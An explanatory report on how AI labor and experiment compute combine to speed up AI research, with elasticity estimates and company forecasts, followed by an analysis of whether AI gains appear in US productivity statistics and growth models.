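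The slow tasks also take up more of the researcher's time, rising from 40 percent to 87 percent in the example. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its own researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

### Experiments as a second input

Amdahl's law treats research as a list of tasks that take up someone's time. AI research also needs experiment compute, the computing capacity researchers use to test their ideas. An engineer may write a test in ten minutes instead of a day, but a test that needs a thousand chips for a week will still take a week to run.

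Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. The most common is the Cobb-Douglas function:

R = L^a × C^(1 − a)

R is the speed of research. L is serial labor acceleration, or how many times faster staff without AI would have to work at everything to match what they do with it. C is experiment compute, as a multiple of what the company would have had anyway. All three equal 1 without AI. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labor. Doubling both labor and compute doubles the speed of research, but doubling labor alone multiplies it by 2^a.

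Redwood Research puts the weight of labor at 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for compute. If labor speeds up fourfold and compute stays the same, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.14, times as fast.

Models also improve because companies train them on more computing power, which faster researchers don't provide. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. Only the first part speeds up, so overall progress goes

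⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓

or about 1.75 times faster. Doubling overall progress would take a labor acceleration of about 5.3.

These weights are judgments, and Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor too. The answer changes a lot:

| Weight of labor | Research speed with fourfold labor | Overall progress with fourfold labor | Labor acceleration needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
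| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.65 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Software's two-thirds share is also uncertain. If software improvements cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year and training compute grows fivefold, as Epoch AI and Globaia estimate, software accounts for only 53 percent of the growth in effective compute. Labor would then have to speed up about sevenfold to double the overall pace of progress.

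### Why the elasticity decides the long-run answer

The Cobb-Douglas function has no ceiling. However scarce the machines are, a company can always make research faster by adding enough labor. If that seems too generous, a more general function lets us choose how well one input can replace the other. It is known as the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

R = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

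The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ is a convenient way of writing it. If labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants the cheapest mix will use about σ percent more compute per worker. The inputs are substitutes, like trains and buses, when σ is above 1, and complements, like buses and drivers, when it is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

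With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. Keeping Redwood Research's weights, the formula becomes

R = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ L + 0.45 ÷ C)

With no extra compute, Amdahl's law applies, with 55 percent of the work sped up. If labor goes four times faster, research goes 1.7 times faster. Unlimited labor would make research only about 2.2 times faster (1 ÷ 0.45) and overall progress at most 1.8 times faster.

| Labor acceleration | Research speed, σ = 0.5 | Research speed, σ = 1 | Research speed, σ = 2 |
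|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 12.6 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 | No limit | No limit |

When labor is twice as fast, the three elasticities imply almost the same speedup in research, so a company could hardly tell from its own experience which one is right. When labor is a hundred times as fast, the highest estimate is sixteen times the lowest. People who agree about how much AI helps today can therefore disagree widely about how fast research will go once AI does most of the work.

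Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on the speedup, but the ceiling may be too high to matter for years. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.8, research could go up to 24 times faster. Showing that labor and compute are complements is therefore not enough to show that a shortage of compute will soon stop research from speeding up. Redwood Research thinks the true function is closer to Cobb-Douglas, at least while labor and compute grow less than thirtyfold, and is less sure about larger increases.

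The calculations so far also assume that AI labor takes no compute away from experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the compute that runs the agents as a possible bottleneck, alongside human labor, experiment compute, training compute and data. Agents and experiments may need the same machines. If running the agents that quadruple labor takes a fifth of a company's experiment compute, the research speedup falls from 2.15 to 1.9 under Cobb-Douglas, and from 1.7 to 1.4 with an elasticity of 0.5.

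### Estimating the elasticity from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how four AI developers responded to changing prices, since nobody has randomly varied how many people and how much compute an AI company has. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily substitute compute for people, they should have bought far more of it per employee.

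Assuming that companies choose the cheapest mix, the elasticity is the slope of a straight line:

ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of computing. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes.

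The second version of the estimate changes what counts as an input, because researchers may need to test ideas on models almost as large as the company's best one, and those models keep growing. The input is now the number of these near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

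The same purchases can make compute and staff look like substitutes or complements, depending on whether compute is measured by its total amount or by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. Suppose the price of computing halves while wages and staff numbers stay the same, and a company buys ten times as much research compute. Compute and staff then look like strong substitutes, because compute per employee rose tenfold when its price only halved. But suppose the company's best model now also takes ten times as much compute to train. Each near-frontier experiment then costs five times as much, yet the company runs as many per employee as before, so experiments and staff look like perfect complements.

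Whitfill and Wu don't think either version is clearly right. If the first were correct, adding the size of training runs to it should have made no difference, but it made a huge one. The second relies on worse data. In 2024, OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training, and the researchers applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments at each company stayed constant, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

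Calculating computing costs differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, but left the second near zero. Staff counts included people outside research, and many wage figures came from job advertisements and salary websites.

The data also end just as AI began to contribute to research. Past hiring decisions may be a poor guide to a company that can start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials, which could avoid much of this guesswork. For example, a company might give some randomly chosen teams more compute and others more agents, then compare how many useful methods each team finds.

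### Is compute already holding research back?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that AI developers often devote a large part of their compute to experiments, so a shortage of compute could hold research back. If better models and experiments are strong complements, a shortage of experiments will limit research however capable the models become. The paper cites Whitfill and Wu for this argument, along with a 2025 piece by Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI.

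The argument is strongest for ideas that work only at large scale. A training method may improve a small model and do nothing for a large one, or the reverse, so researchers can't be sure of it until they test it at close to full scale. More efficient software doesn't necessarily reduce the number of chips those tests need. If a new method doubles what a company gets from each chip, it improves the experiments and the final training run equally. If the company then trains a more capable model with the same number of chips, an experiment at, for example, a tenth of that scale needs as many chips as before.

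Researchers can respond by wasting fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu write that labor might substitute for compute because researchers can design experiments more carefully and select better ideas. If a team normally runs ten experiments to find one improvement, and more thought beforehand eliminates half of the nine failures, it finds the same improvement with an average of 5.5 experiments. Agents can also detect failing runs and stop them early.

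The other reply is that researchers can run smaller experiments. If they can accurately predict a large model's behavior from a model a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would take. If researchers have always been able to do this equally well, the elasticity stays the same. But if AI improves the predictions, the effect is like buying more machines. Suppose reliable tests needed only a tenth as much compute as before. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a fourfold labor acceleration, research would go 5.5 times faster instead of 1.7, and the ceiling on the speedup would rise from 2.2 to 22.

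The forecaster Tom Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic without running into a shortage of compute. If he is right, this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks that he has seen economists endorse. A shortage could still begin to matter later, which he always considered more plausible.

How much Anthropic's doubling rules out depends on how much of it came from labor. If AI labor alone made Anthropic's overall progress 1.8 times faster, as METR's guess of 80 percent would imply, an elasticity of 0.5 with Redwood Research's weights would require a labor acceleration of about 120-fold, which is hard to believe. If labor accounted for only 44 percent of the doubling, as a rough calculation from Tadepalli's model suggests, a 3.6-fold acceleration would be enough. If Anthropic expanded its experiment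 compute as its researchers sped up, the doubling is weak evidence about what labor could do with a fixed number of machines.

OpenAI's figures point more toward a shortage of compute. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous forum user reads the charts in OpenAI's November report as showing that experiments per researcher had almost leveled off while token use and lines of code kept rising steeply. The user counts this as evidence against METR's conclusions, because a company with similarly capable models should be getting similar help from them.

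A company whose machines are always busy would run a steady number of experiments. But experiments may have become larger or better chosen, so a steady number could still yield more findings. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

### How much labor would double progress?

Anthropic treats a doubling of overall progress as an early warning, so several forecasters have worked out what labor acceleration would cause one.

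| Estimate | Labor acceleration needed | What doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 | Research alone |
| Redwood Research | 5.3 | Overall progress |
| AI Futures Project | About 8 | Overall progress |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 at first, perhaps 10 by now | Overall progress |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Perhaps 40 | Overall progress |

Kwa uses Redwood Research's weights, so the first two rows differ only because Kwa leaves out progress from larger training runs. Redwood Research describes its model as a simplified version, with somewhat different constants, of a more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The figure of 8 is Redwood's understanding of what the more detailed model implies.

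Cotra gives labor and experiment compute roughly equal weight, so when only labor speeds up, it must accelerate by the square of the research speedup. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would require research to go two to three times faster, and therefore labor to go four to nine times faster. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help. Cotra therefore guesses that Anthropic's staff may now be working about ten times faster, and notes that this is close to the twelvefold speedup they report.

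Anthropic's own estimate is much higher. In the system card for Mythos Preview, it said that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it had observed. Its staff had reported a fourfold gain, so the company seemed to mean about fortyfold. Redwood Research was very skeptical of this estimate. By its formula, a fortyfold labor acceleration would make overall progress 5.4 times faster.

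Different assumptions could explain the gap without any arithmetic error. Redwood Research's formula would give Anthropic's result if the weight of labor were 0.25 instead of 0.55, or if the weights stayed the same and the elasticity were about 0.55. Both assumptions are defensible. Anthropic may also have meant that staff would have to report fortyfold gains in its survey, perhaps because it thinks they greatly overstate them. The company has not published its method.

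The fortyfold figure now looks too high. By the fall, staff were reporting a twelvefold speedup, and Anthropic told investors that it might reach the doubling very soon. If those staff reports are still exaggerated, the labor speedup needed for the doubling is less than twelvefold. But other causes may have contributed to the faster progress, so the figure for labor alone could be higher.

Compute will also grow while labor speeds up. Kwa notes that it is tripling every year, which on Redwood Research's weights multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year even if labor does not change. If compute grew eightfold in two years and labor acceleration reached 3.5, total research effort would be 5.1 times its starting level. Progress would speed up by less than that, because research already depended on growing compute to keep a steady pace as ideas became harder to find.

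### What forecasters expect inside the companies

Some forecasts made earlier in 2026 now look too cautious. Greenblatt expected an overall speedup of at most 1.3 times for the year, and in July Kwa wrote that research could reach twice its normal speed "in the next year or so". If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic's overall progress was already twice as fast as normal by October.

METR has not published a number for the coming year. According to Mowshowitz, it found no obvious bottleneck and no strong diminishing returns that would prevent research at Anthropic from accelerating further. METR had access to Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, but it says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also keeps adding compute, so METR's finding does not show what would happen if that growth stopped.

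Some forecasts extend a trend. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through Anthropic's figures, under 1 percent in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, reaches half of the work in February 2027 and all of it a year later. An S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, would reach half by October 2026. Even a score of 100 percent would not mean full automation, since people supervise the work that Claude leads.

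Cotra's forecast adds a feedback loop. If better AI makes researchers faster, they produce the next improvement sooner, which makes them faster still. Cotra says that naively extrapolating this compounding acceleration implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

With a fixed amount of compute, an elasticity of 0.5 and Redwood Research's weights, overall progress could never exceed 1.8 times its original pace, however fast the researchers became. An improvement that now takes a year would still take at least six and a half months. Without that limit, if each such improvement doubled the pace of progress, the second would take six months, the third three, and any number of them would fit into two years. Rising compute would relax the limit, but the growing difficulty of finding ideas would slow progress whether compute was fixed or rising.

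METR's findings made Davidson much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, because AI is already better at this work and improving faster than Davidson had realized. Davidson considered them only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of experiments may still limit what the extra labor can achieve.

In the fall of 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had predicted the company would have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI says it met the first target on time, by its own measurements, and is making "strong progress" toward the second.

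The automated researcher of 2028 would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune, though OpenAI intends it to work under human supervision. OpenAI supports the forecast with evidence that its agents are handling longer tasks and succeeding more often, but it has not published a calculation that derives the March 2028 date from those trends. A company can also influence whether it meets a date set for its own project, by moving staff and compute to the project or by choosing what counts as success.

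If the goal were met, the speedup in research would still depend on how well labor can substitute for compute. Suppose automated researchers gave OpenAI a hundredfold labor acceleration with no extra experiment compute. Under Redwood Research's Cobb-Douglas formula, overall progress would be almost nine times faster. With the same weights but an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it would be 1.8 times faster, only slightly more than with a tenfold labor acceleration.

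## Do the gains show up in national productivity statistics?

US labor productivity has grown faster since 2023 than it did in the 2010s. Some of that increase might reflect AI, if research at a leading AI company now moves twice as fast and engineers elsewhere are also producing more. But the rise began before most companies had adopted AI, and the people AI has helped most are a small part of the economy.

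### The official figures

BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) estimates that in US private businesses outside farming, labor productivity grew 2.2 percent in 2025 and total factor productivity grew 0.8 percent.

| Period | Labor productivity, growth per year | Total factor productivity, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
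| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Productivity grew 2.2 percent in 2025, faster than in the weak years after the 2008 financial crisis but ordinary by the standards of the 1990s. Growth was also slower than in 2024, before coding agents were common. Of the 2.2 percent, about 0.9 percentage points came from workers having more capital, such as software and equipment, and 0.4 from a more skilled workforce.

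The quarterly figures have swung widely since then, partly because of revisions. BLS first put growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8 percent (*Productivity and Costs*, March 2026), then cut this to 1.8 percent within weeks (FloorDaily, *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025*, 2026). It also cut its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8 to 0.3 percent (Quartz, 2026). The estimates for the next two quarters were revised upward. The second-quarter figure rose from a first estimate of 1.4 percent (Newsroom America) to 2.1 percent by November (24/7 Wall St., *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts*, 2026). In December, BLS raised the third-quarter figure from 3.6 to 4.9 percent (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

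These are annual rates, which show how much growth there would be over a year if the quarter's pace continued, so a small error in the quarterly figure becomes about four times as large. The December revision came almost entirely from output. BLS raised its estimate of what businesses produced in the quarter by about 0.3 percent, which added 1.2 points to the annual rate.

A single strong quarter is therefore weak evidence. The Productivity Institute (2026) reported 4.9 percent growth for the third quarter of 2025 too, but productivity was only 1.9 percent higher than a year earlier. BLS now describes the 2026 figure of 4.9 percent as the highest since 2020, so it must have revised the 2025 figure down.

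Productivity growth over four quarters is steadier than quarterly growth, and was 2.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026. But even annual figures are too noisy to show a small change in the trend quickly. Suppose growth in a typical year differs from the trend by about one percentage point. The error in an average over n years is then about 1 ÷ √n points, and a change has to be about twice that size before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting a one-point rise in the trend would therefore take four years of data, and detecting a half-point rise would take sixteen.

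### What has happened at software companies?

AI has changed coding more than any other work, so its effects should appear early in the software industry. BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) reports that software publishers' output per hour rose 12.9 percent in 2025, the largest increase among the 30 service industries it covers. Their output grew 12.1 percent while hours worked fell 0.7 percent.

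That is a big jump from 0.5 percent in 2022, 6.9 percent in 2023 and 4.0 percent in 2024 (BLS, *Labor Productivity for Information*, 2026). But software publishers' productivity has grown by an average of 9.7 percent a year since 1987, so 2025 may have been a return to normal after several slow years. Figures for one industry in one year also jump for reasons unrelated to AI; railroad productivity, for example, rose 11.3 percent in 2025. And some of the publishers' growth may have come from selling AI products, which adds to output even if their own engineers work no faster.

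Computer systems design, the industry that builds software and computer systems for clients, is harder to judge because that release does not cover its productivity. BLS's *Hours Worked for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* (2026) shows that hours worked in the industry grew 4.9 percent in 2022, then fell 2.3 percent in 2024 and 0.2 percent in 2025. Fewer hours would be consistent with agents doing more of the work, but hours fell more in 2024, when agents could do much less than in 2025.

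The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA)'s *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (2026) measures total factor productivity by industry. It shows that productivity grew faster in nine of the eleven industries that use AI most than in the economy as a whole between 2021 and 2024. BEA does not claim that AI was the reason. Companies in fast-improving industries may be quicker to try new tools, and much of the period came before or soon after ChatGPT's release. The wider information sector contributed slightly less to national productivity growth in those years than it had between 1997 and 2021.

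In *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), the St. Louis Fed calculates that output per worker in the sector rose 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent for the whole economy. The sector's average since 2010 is 7.7 percent. The St. Louis Fed thinks these may be early signs of gains from AI, though the sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers.

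The gains may be showing up in national statistics, but AI could raise labor productivity, or output per worker, without making anyone better at their job. A data center needs few staff once it is running, so a company that fills one with chips and rents them out produces a lot per worker. The chips can therefore raise labor productivity without raising total factor productivity, which also accounts for the capital used.

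### Why a large gain in a small sector adds so little

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how improvements in separate industries add up. To a first approximation, the gain for the whole economy is the sum of each industry's gain multiplied by its size:

growth in national productivity ≈ Σ (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × growth in industry's productivity

Productivity here means total factor productivity. Each industry's weight is based on its sales because a more efficient industry saves on all its inputs, including those it buys from other industries. If productivity is measured using only the value an industry adds, the weight is the industry's share of GDP.

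The same reasoning works for an occupation, using total pay instead of sales. Suppose employers keep hiring programmers until the last one adds just enough output to cover the salary. Making every programmer 1 percent more productive is then like hiring 1 percent more of them for free, and adds output worth 1 percent of programmers' total pay.

BLS counted about 1.7 million software developers in the US in 2024, with median pay of about $133,000, and about 40,000 computer research scientists, with median pay of about $141,000. Together they earned roughly $230 billion. Benefits make up about 30 percent of the cost of employing people, so employing them cost around $330 billion, or 1.1 percent of a GDP of about $29 trillion.

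Doubling the productivity of everyone in these occupations would therefore raise output by up to 1.1 percent. This is probably an overestimate, because Hulten's result is exact only for small changes, and each extra program is worth less as software becomes plentiful. If developers' work combines with everything else in the Cobb-Douglas form, the gain is about 0.8 percent. If nobody wants any more software, and half the developers move to other jobs where they produce as much value as before, the gain is about 0.6 percent.

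This is a one-time rise in the level of output. Spread over three years, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, which could easily go unnoticed in data this noisy. The estimate assumes that every developer in the country becomes twice as productive. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools raised releases of finished software by about 30 percent. By the same arithmetic, that increase would add about 0.3 percent to output in total.

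For a few AI companies, the direct effect is much smaller still. If they employ 10,000 research staff between them at an average cost of $1 million each, the total is $10 billion, or about 0.03 percent of GDP. Doubling their productivity would therefore add at most 0.03 percent to output, about a tenth of the December revision to a single quarter's output.

A small industry can visibly raise national productivity if it improves quickly for decades. Makers of computers and electronics account for only about 1.5 percent of US output but produced more than a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity between 1997 and 2024. They contributed 0.17 percentage points a year, which implies that their own productivity grew by about 11 percent a year. Much of that growth shows up only because statisticians count a faster computer as more output than a slower one.

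The recent surge in the information sector is also large enough to raise national productivity growth noticeably. The sector produces roughly 5.5 percent of GDP, and its output per worker grew six percentage points faster last year than its average since 2010. This would add about 0.3 points to national growth in output per worker, a third of the amount by which that growth exceeded its own average.

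### What do workers and companies report across the economy?

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) regularly survey several thousand working-age Americans about how much they use generative AI and how much time it saves them. In August 2025, people used it for 5.7 percent of all working hours. Across all workers, including non-users, the reported time savings equaled 1.6 percent of hours. Using a standard model of production, the researchers estimated that generative AI had raised US labor productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, or about half a percent a year.

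People may use the saved time to do more work, to do the same work better, or to take longer breaks. Only doing more work reliably adds to measured output.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could plausibly change, including software development, accounting and teaching. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their time on average. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent.

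Some workers may still have become more productive. An accountant who finishes 3 percent more work may be paid the same, so that the employer or its customers benefit instead. The results are also limited to the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. They do make it unlikely that chatbots had transformed these jobs by then, since a very large gain would probably have changed pay or hours.

Executives see AI's effects on their companies' output more directly. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the companies used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, again about half a percent a year.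 IP Carrier's *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026) cites the survey as a reason to doubt that AI explains the recent rise.

Executives may not notice a gain of 1 or 2 percent, especially one that employees keep to themselves. But they would notice if staff produced twice as much, so the survey suggests the productivity multiples from AI companies are far from typical.

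Anthropic's estimate is higher because it assumes that companies have widely adopted AI, so it doesn't measure how much productivity has risen so far. Tamkin and McCrory used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken people without AI. They combined the time savings using Hulten's theorem and concluded that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth over a decade. In January 2026, Anthropic cut this to roughly one point after accounting for tasks that Claude fails.

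### Where could the missing gains be?

Exaggeration probably explains part of the gap between a fourfold gain at Anthropic and a national gain of half a percent a year. But it can't explain why the national effect is small, because the effect estimated from national surveys is small even if everyone's answers are accurate. If people save only half as much time as they say, the estimate from Bick and colleagues falls from 1.3 percent to about 0.65 percent.

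The share of working hours in which people use AI makes a bigger difference. If AI makes an hour of work a third more productive and people use it for 5.7 percent of their hours, output rises by about 1.9 percent. If they used it for a quarter of their hours with the same gain per hour, output would rise by about 8 percent. The executives in the international survey used AI themselves for only an hour and a half a week on average.

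Computers also spread for many years before productivity growth picked up. In 1987 Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) compares the present with that period. Labor productivity sped up in the mid-1990s and grew 3.3 percent a year from 1996 to 2004.

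Some of that growth came from making better computers, and some from companies that had learned to use them. Retailers made the second-largest contribution to growth in total factor productivity between 1997 and 2024, well ahead of software publishers. A shop gains little from a back-office computer until it uses sales records to decide what to order, which means changing its warehouses, suppliers and managers' jobs. Generative AI has spread faster than personal computers did, so the delay may be shorter this time, but companies still have to make changes like these.

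Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that such changes take time and also distort the statistics. Suppose a company of 100 people that normally sells $20 million of software a year assigns ten of them to redesign its work around agents. Sales fall to $18 million while total hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The ten people are building something valuable, but it isn't for sale and the national accounts don't count it as investment. If the redesign then makes all 100 people 20 percent more productive, sales rise to $24 million. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, more than the true gain of 20 percent. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

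Brynjolfsson and colleagues used companies' stock market values to infer how much of this hidden investment had accompanied computers and software. Counting it raised their estimate of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent. The method assumes that investors value companies correctly, so during a bubble it would count some of the overvaluation as real investment.

Hidden investment can conceal one percentage point of growth in a year only if it exceeds the previous year's by about 1 percent of GDP, or $300 billion. That is more than Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of everything the US AI sector produced in 2025. But it equals only about 24 minutes of work a week for each full-time employee, and many people probably spend that long learning to use AI and rearranging their work around it. The J-curve could therefore plausibly hide a point of growth in one year. To hide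 another point the next year, each employee would have to spend another 24 minutes a week on this.

Valuing research at cost hides gains at AI companies in particular. If those companies spend $60 billion a year on research, including computing, and doubling their productivity yields twice as many findings for the same money, GDP misses output equal to about 0.2 percent of its total. An estimate based on staff pay alone would be far smaller, but even 0.2 percent is too little to change national productivity statistics much. GDP does count the sales of products that result from the findings.

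The growth that statistics miss by not fully adjusting for AI's improving quality is much harder to estimate. Korinek and McKelvey estimate quality-adjusted growth of more than 2,000 percent a year. If the AI sector is 0.8 percent of GDP, that would add at least 16 percentage points to GDP growth at prices from before the improvement, but only 0.8 points at prices from after it. Measures of uplift also differ depending on whether they use the old or new basket, but here the gap is so wide that the calculation can't settle how much growth is missing.

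Productivity statistics already capture much of the improvement in AI models' quality, because when a company buys a better model, the benefit should appear in whatever the company sells. Statisticians are more likely to miss gains to consumers, such as good free medical advice that replaces a useless web search. Those gains may matter a lot to people, but they would not raise businesses' measured output per hour.

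### Has a productivity upturn begun?

In a February 2026 Financial Times article, Erik Brynjolfsson argued that the upward part of the J-curve had started. BLS had just cut its count of US jobs by about 400,000, while GDP was still growing strongly, so fewer people had produced the same output. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and took this as a sign that companies were moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it.

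The official figure was lower. According to FloorDaily's report of the revised data, average productivity was 2.1 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024, and fourth-quarter productivity was up 2.5 percent from a year earlier. A March 2026 Economist article, carried in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, had estimated growth of 1.9 percent, slightly below the long-run average.

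Yet productivity growth has improved over a longer period. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) puts growth in output per hour at 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022. An extra percentage point a year adds up to about 2.5 percent over the two and a half years to summer 2025. AI would explain only about half of that gain, even if people had turned all the time they reported saving into output.

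The timing is also wrong for AI to be the main cause. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) notes that productivity took off before most companies had adopted AI. Something else must have started the rise, though AI may since have helped sustain it.

One possible explanation is the business cycle. When demand is strong, a restaurant can serve 110 meals with the staff and kitchen that used to serve 100. Output per hour rises by 10 percent, but the restaurant's methods have not improved, and the staff may not be able to keep up the pace. The Overshoot explains that economists at the San Francisco Fed try to remove this effect from their estimates of total factor productivity.

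The San Francisco Fed's adjusted productivity measure, which accounts for how hard people and machines are working, has not risen along with labor productivity. The bank's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (May 2026) concludes that the gains so far come from better tools for workers and not from broader advances. Williams (2026), in *A Quick Caution in the Productivity Data*, reads the same data as a typical recovery from a recession, driven by investment and by people and machines working harder than they can sustain. The San Francisco Fed's economists are more hopeful because the signals were similarly mixed at the start of the 1990s boom. Nobody can directly observe how hard people are working, so the adjustment could remove some real gains by mistake.

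Investment in data centers is another possible explanation, since it can raise output per hour whether or not anyone benefits from the AI that runs there. The Economist article cites an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that data centers and related investment produced about 90 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The contribution to American production is smaller than this because GDP subtracts imports, including imported chips.

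BLS's figures for 2025 give this explanation only limited support. Capital grew by 2.7 percent, about as fast as in the previous four years, and extra capital per hour contributed slightly less to labor productivity growth than in 2024. Capital does explain some of the longer-term improvement. Annual labor productivity growth was 0.7 percentage points higher in 2019–2025 than in 2007–2019. Total factor productivity accounts for 0.4 points of that increase, and capital accounts for most of the rest. But BLS does not adjust for how hard people and machines are working, so the 0.4 points could include part of the cyclical effect.

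Changes in the workforce could distort the figures in either direction. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) discusses speculation that changes in the status of immigrant workers explain both slow employment growth and fast productivity growth. If people leave the country, hours fall, but the effect on output per hour depends on which jobs they did. If they keep working but drop out of the official data, the statistics still include their output but not their hours. If the share of hours missed rose by half a percentage point in a year, measured productivity growth would be about half a point too high, as large as the yearly gain attributed to AI in surveys.

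Comparing countries helps separate the effects of AI from causes particular to the United States. British companies can buy the same AI models, but in November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the UK's official economic forecasts, cut its forecast of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 percent a year after a long run of disappointing results. British companies may have been slower to use AI well, or the American improvement may be due more to strong demand and heavy investment than to AI.

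## How much could automated research add to economic growth?

Doubling the productivity of every researcher at a few AI companies would add at most about 0.03 percent to GDP if we count only their own work. But other people can use what the researchers discover, which could add far more to GDP. Forecasts of AI's effect range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to an economy that doubles in under three years.

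### From research to ideas to growth

In the standard account, research effort produces ideas, and ideas raise total factor productivity. Economists describe the first step with an idea production function:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ ÷ A^h

A is the level of productivity, S is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, which reduces the effect of extra effort, and h measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If h were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep productivity growing at the same rate forever, but if h is positive, growth slows unless research effort keeps increasing.

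In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb compared progress in several fields with the number of people working on it. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, the growth produced by a given amount of research halved about every 13 years.

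Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, draw on that work for their model, in which λ is 1 and h is 3. With these values, a 1 percent productivity gain takes eight times as much research after productivity has doubled as it did before.

Suppose research effort grows 3 percent a year, which keeps productivity growing at 1 percent. AI then doubles research effort overnight, after which it continues to grow at 3 percent.

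| Years after the doubling | Productivity growth per year | Productivity, compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | Same |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% higher |
| 20 | 1.4% | 13% higher |
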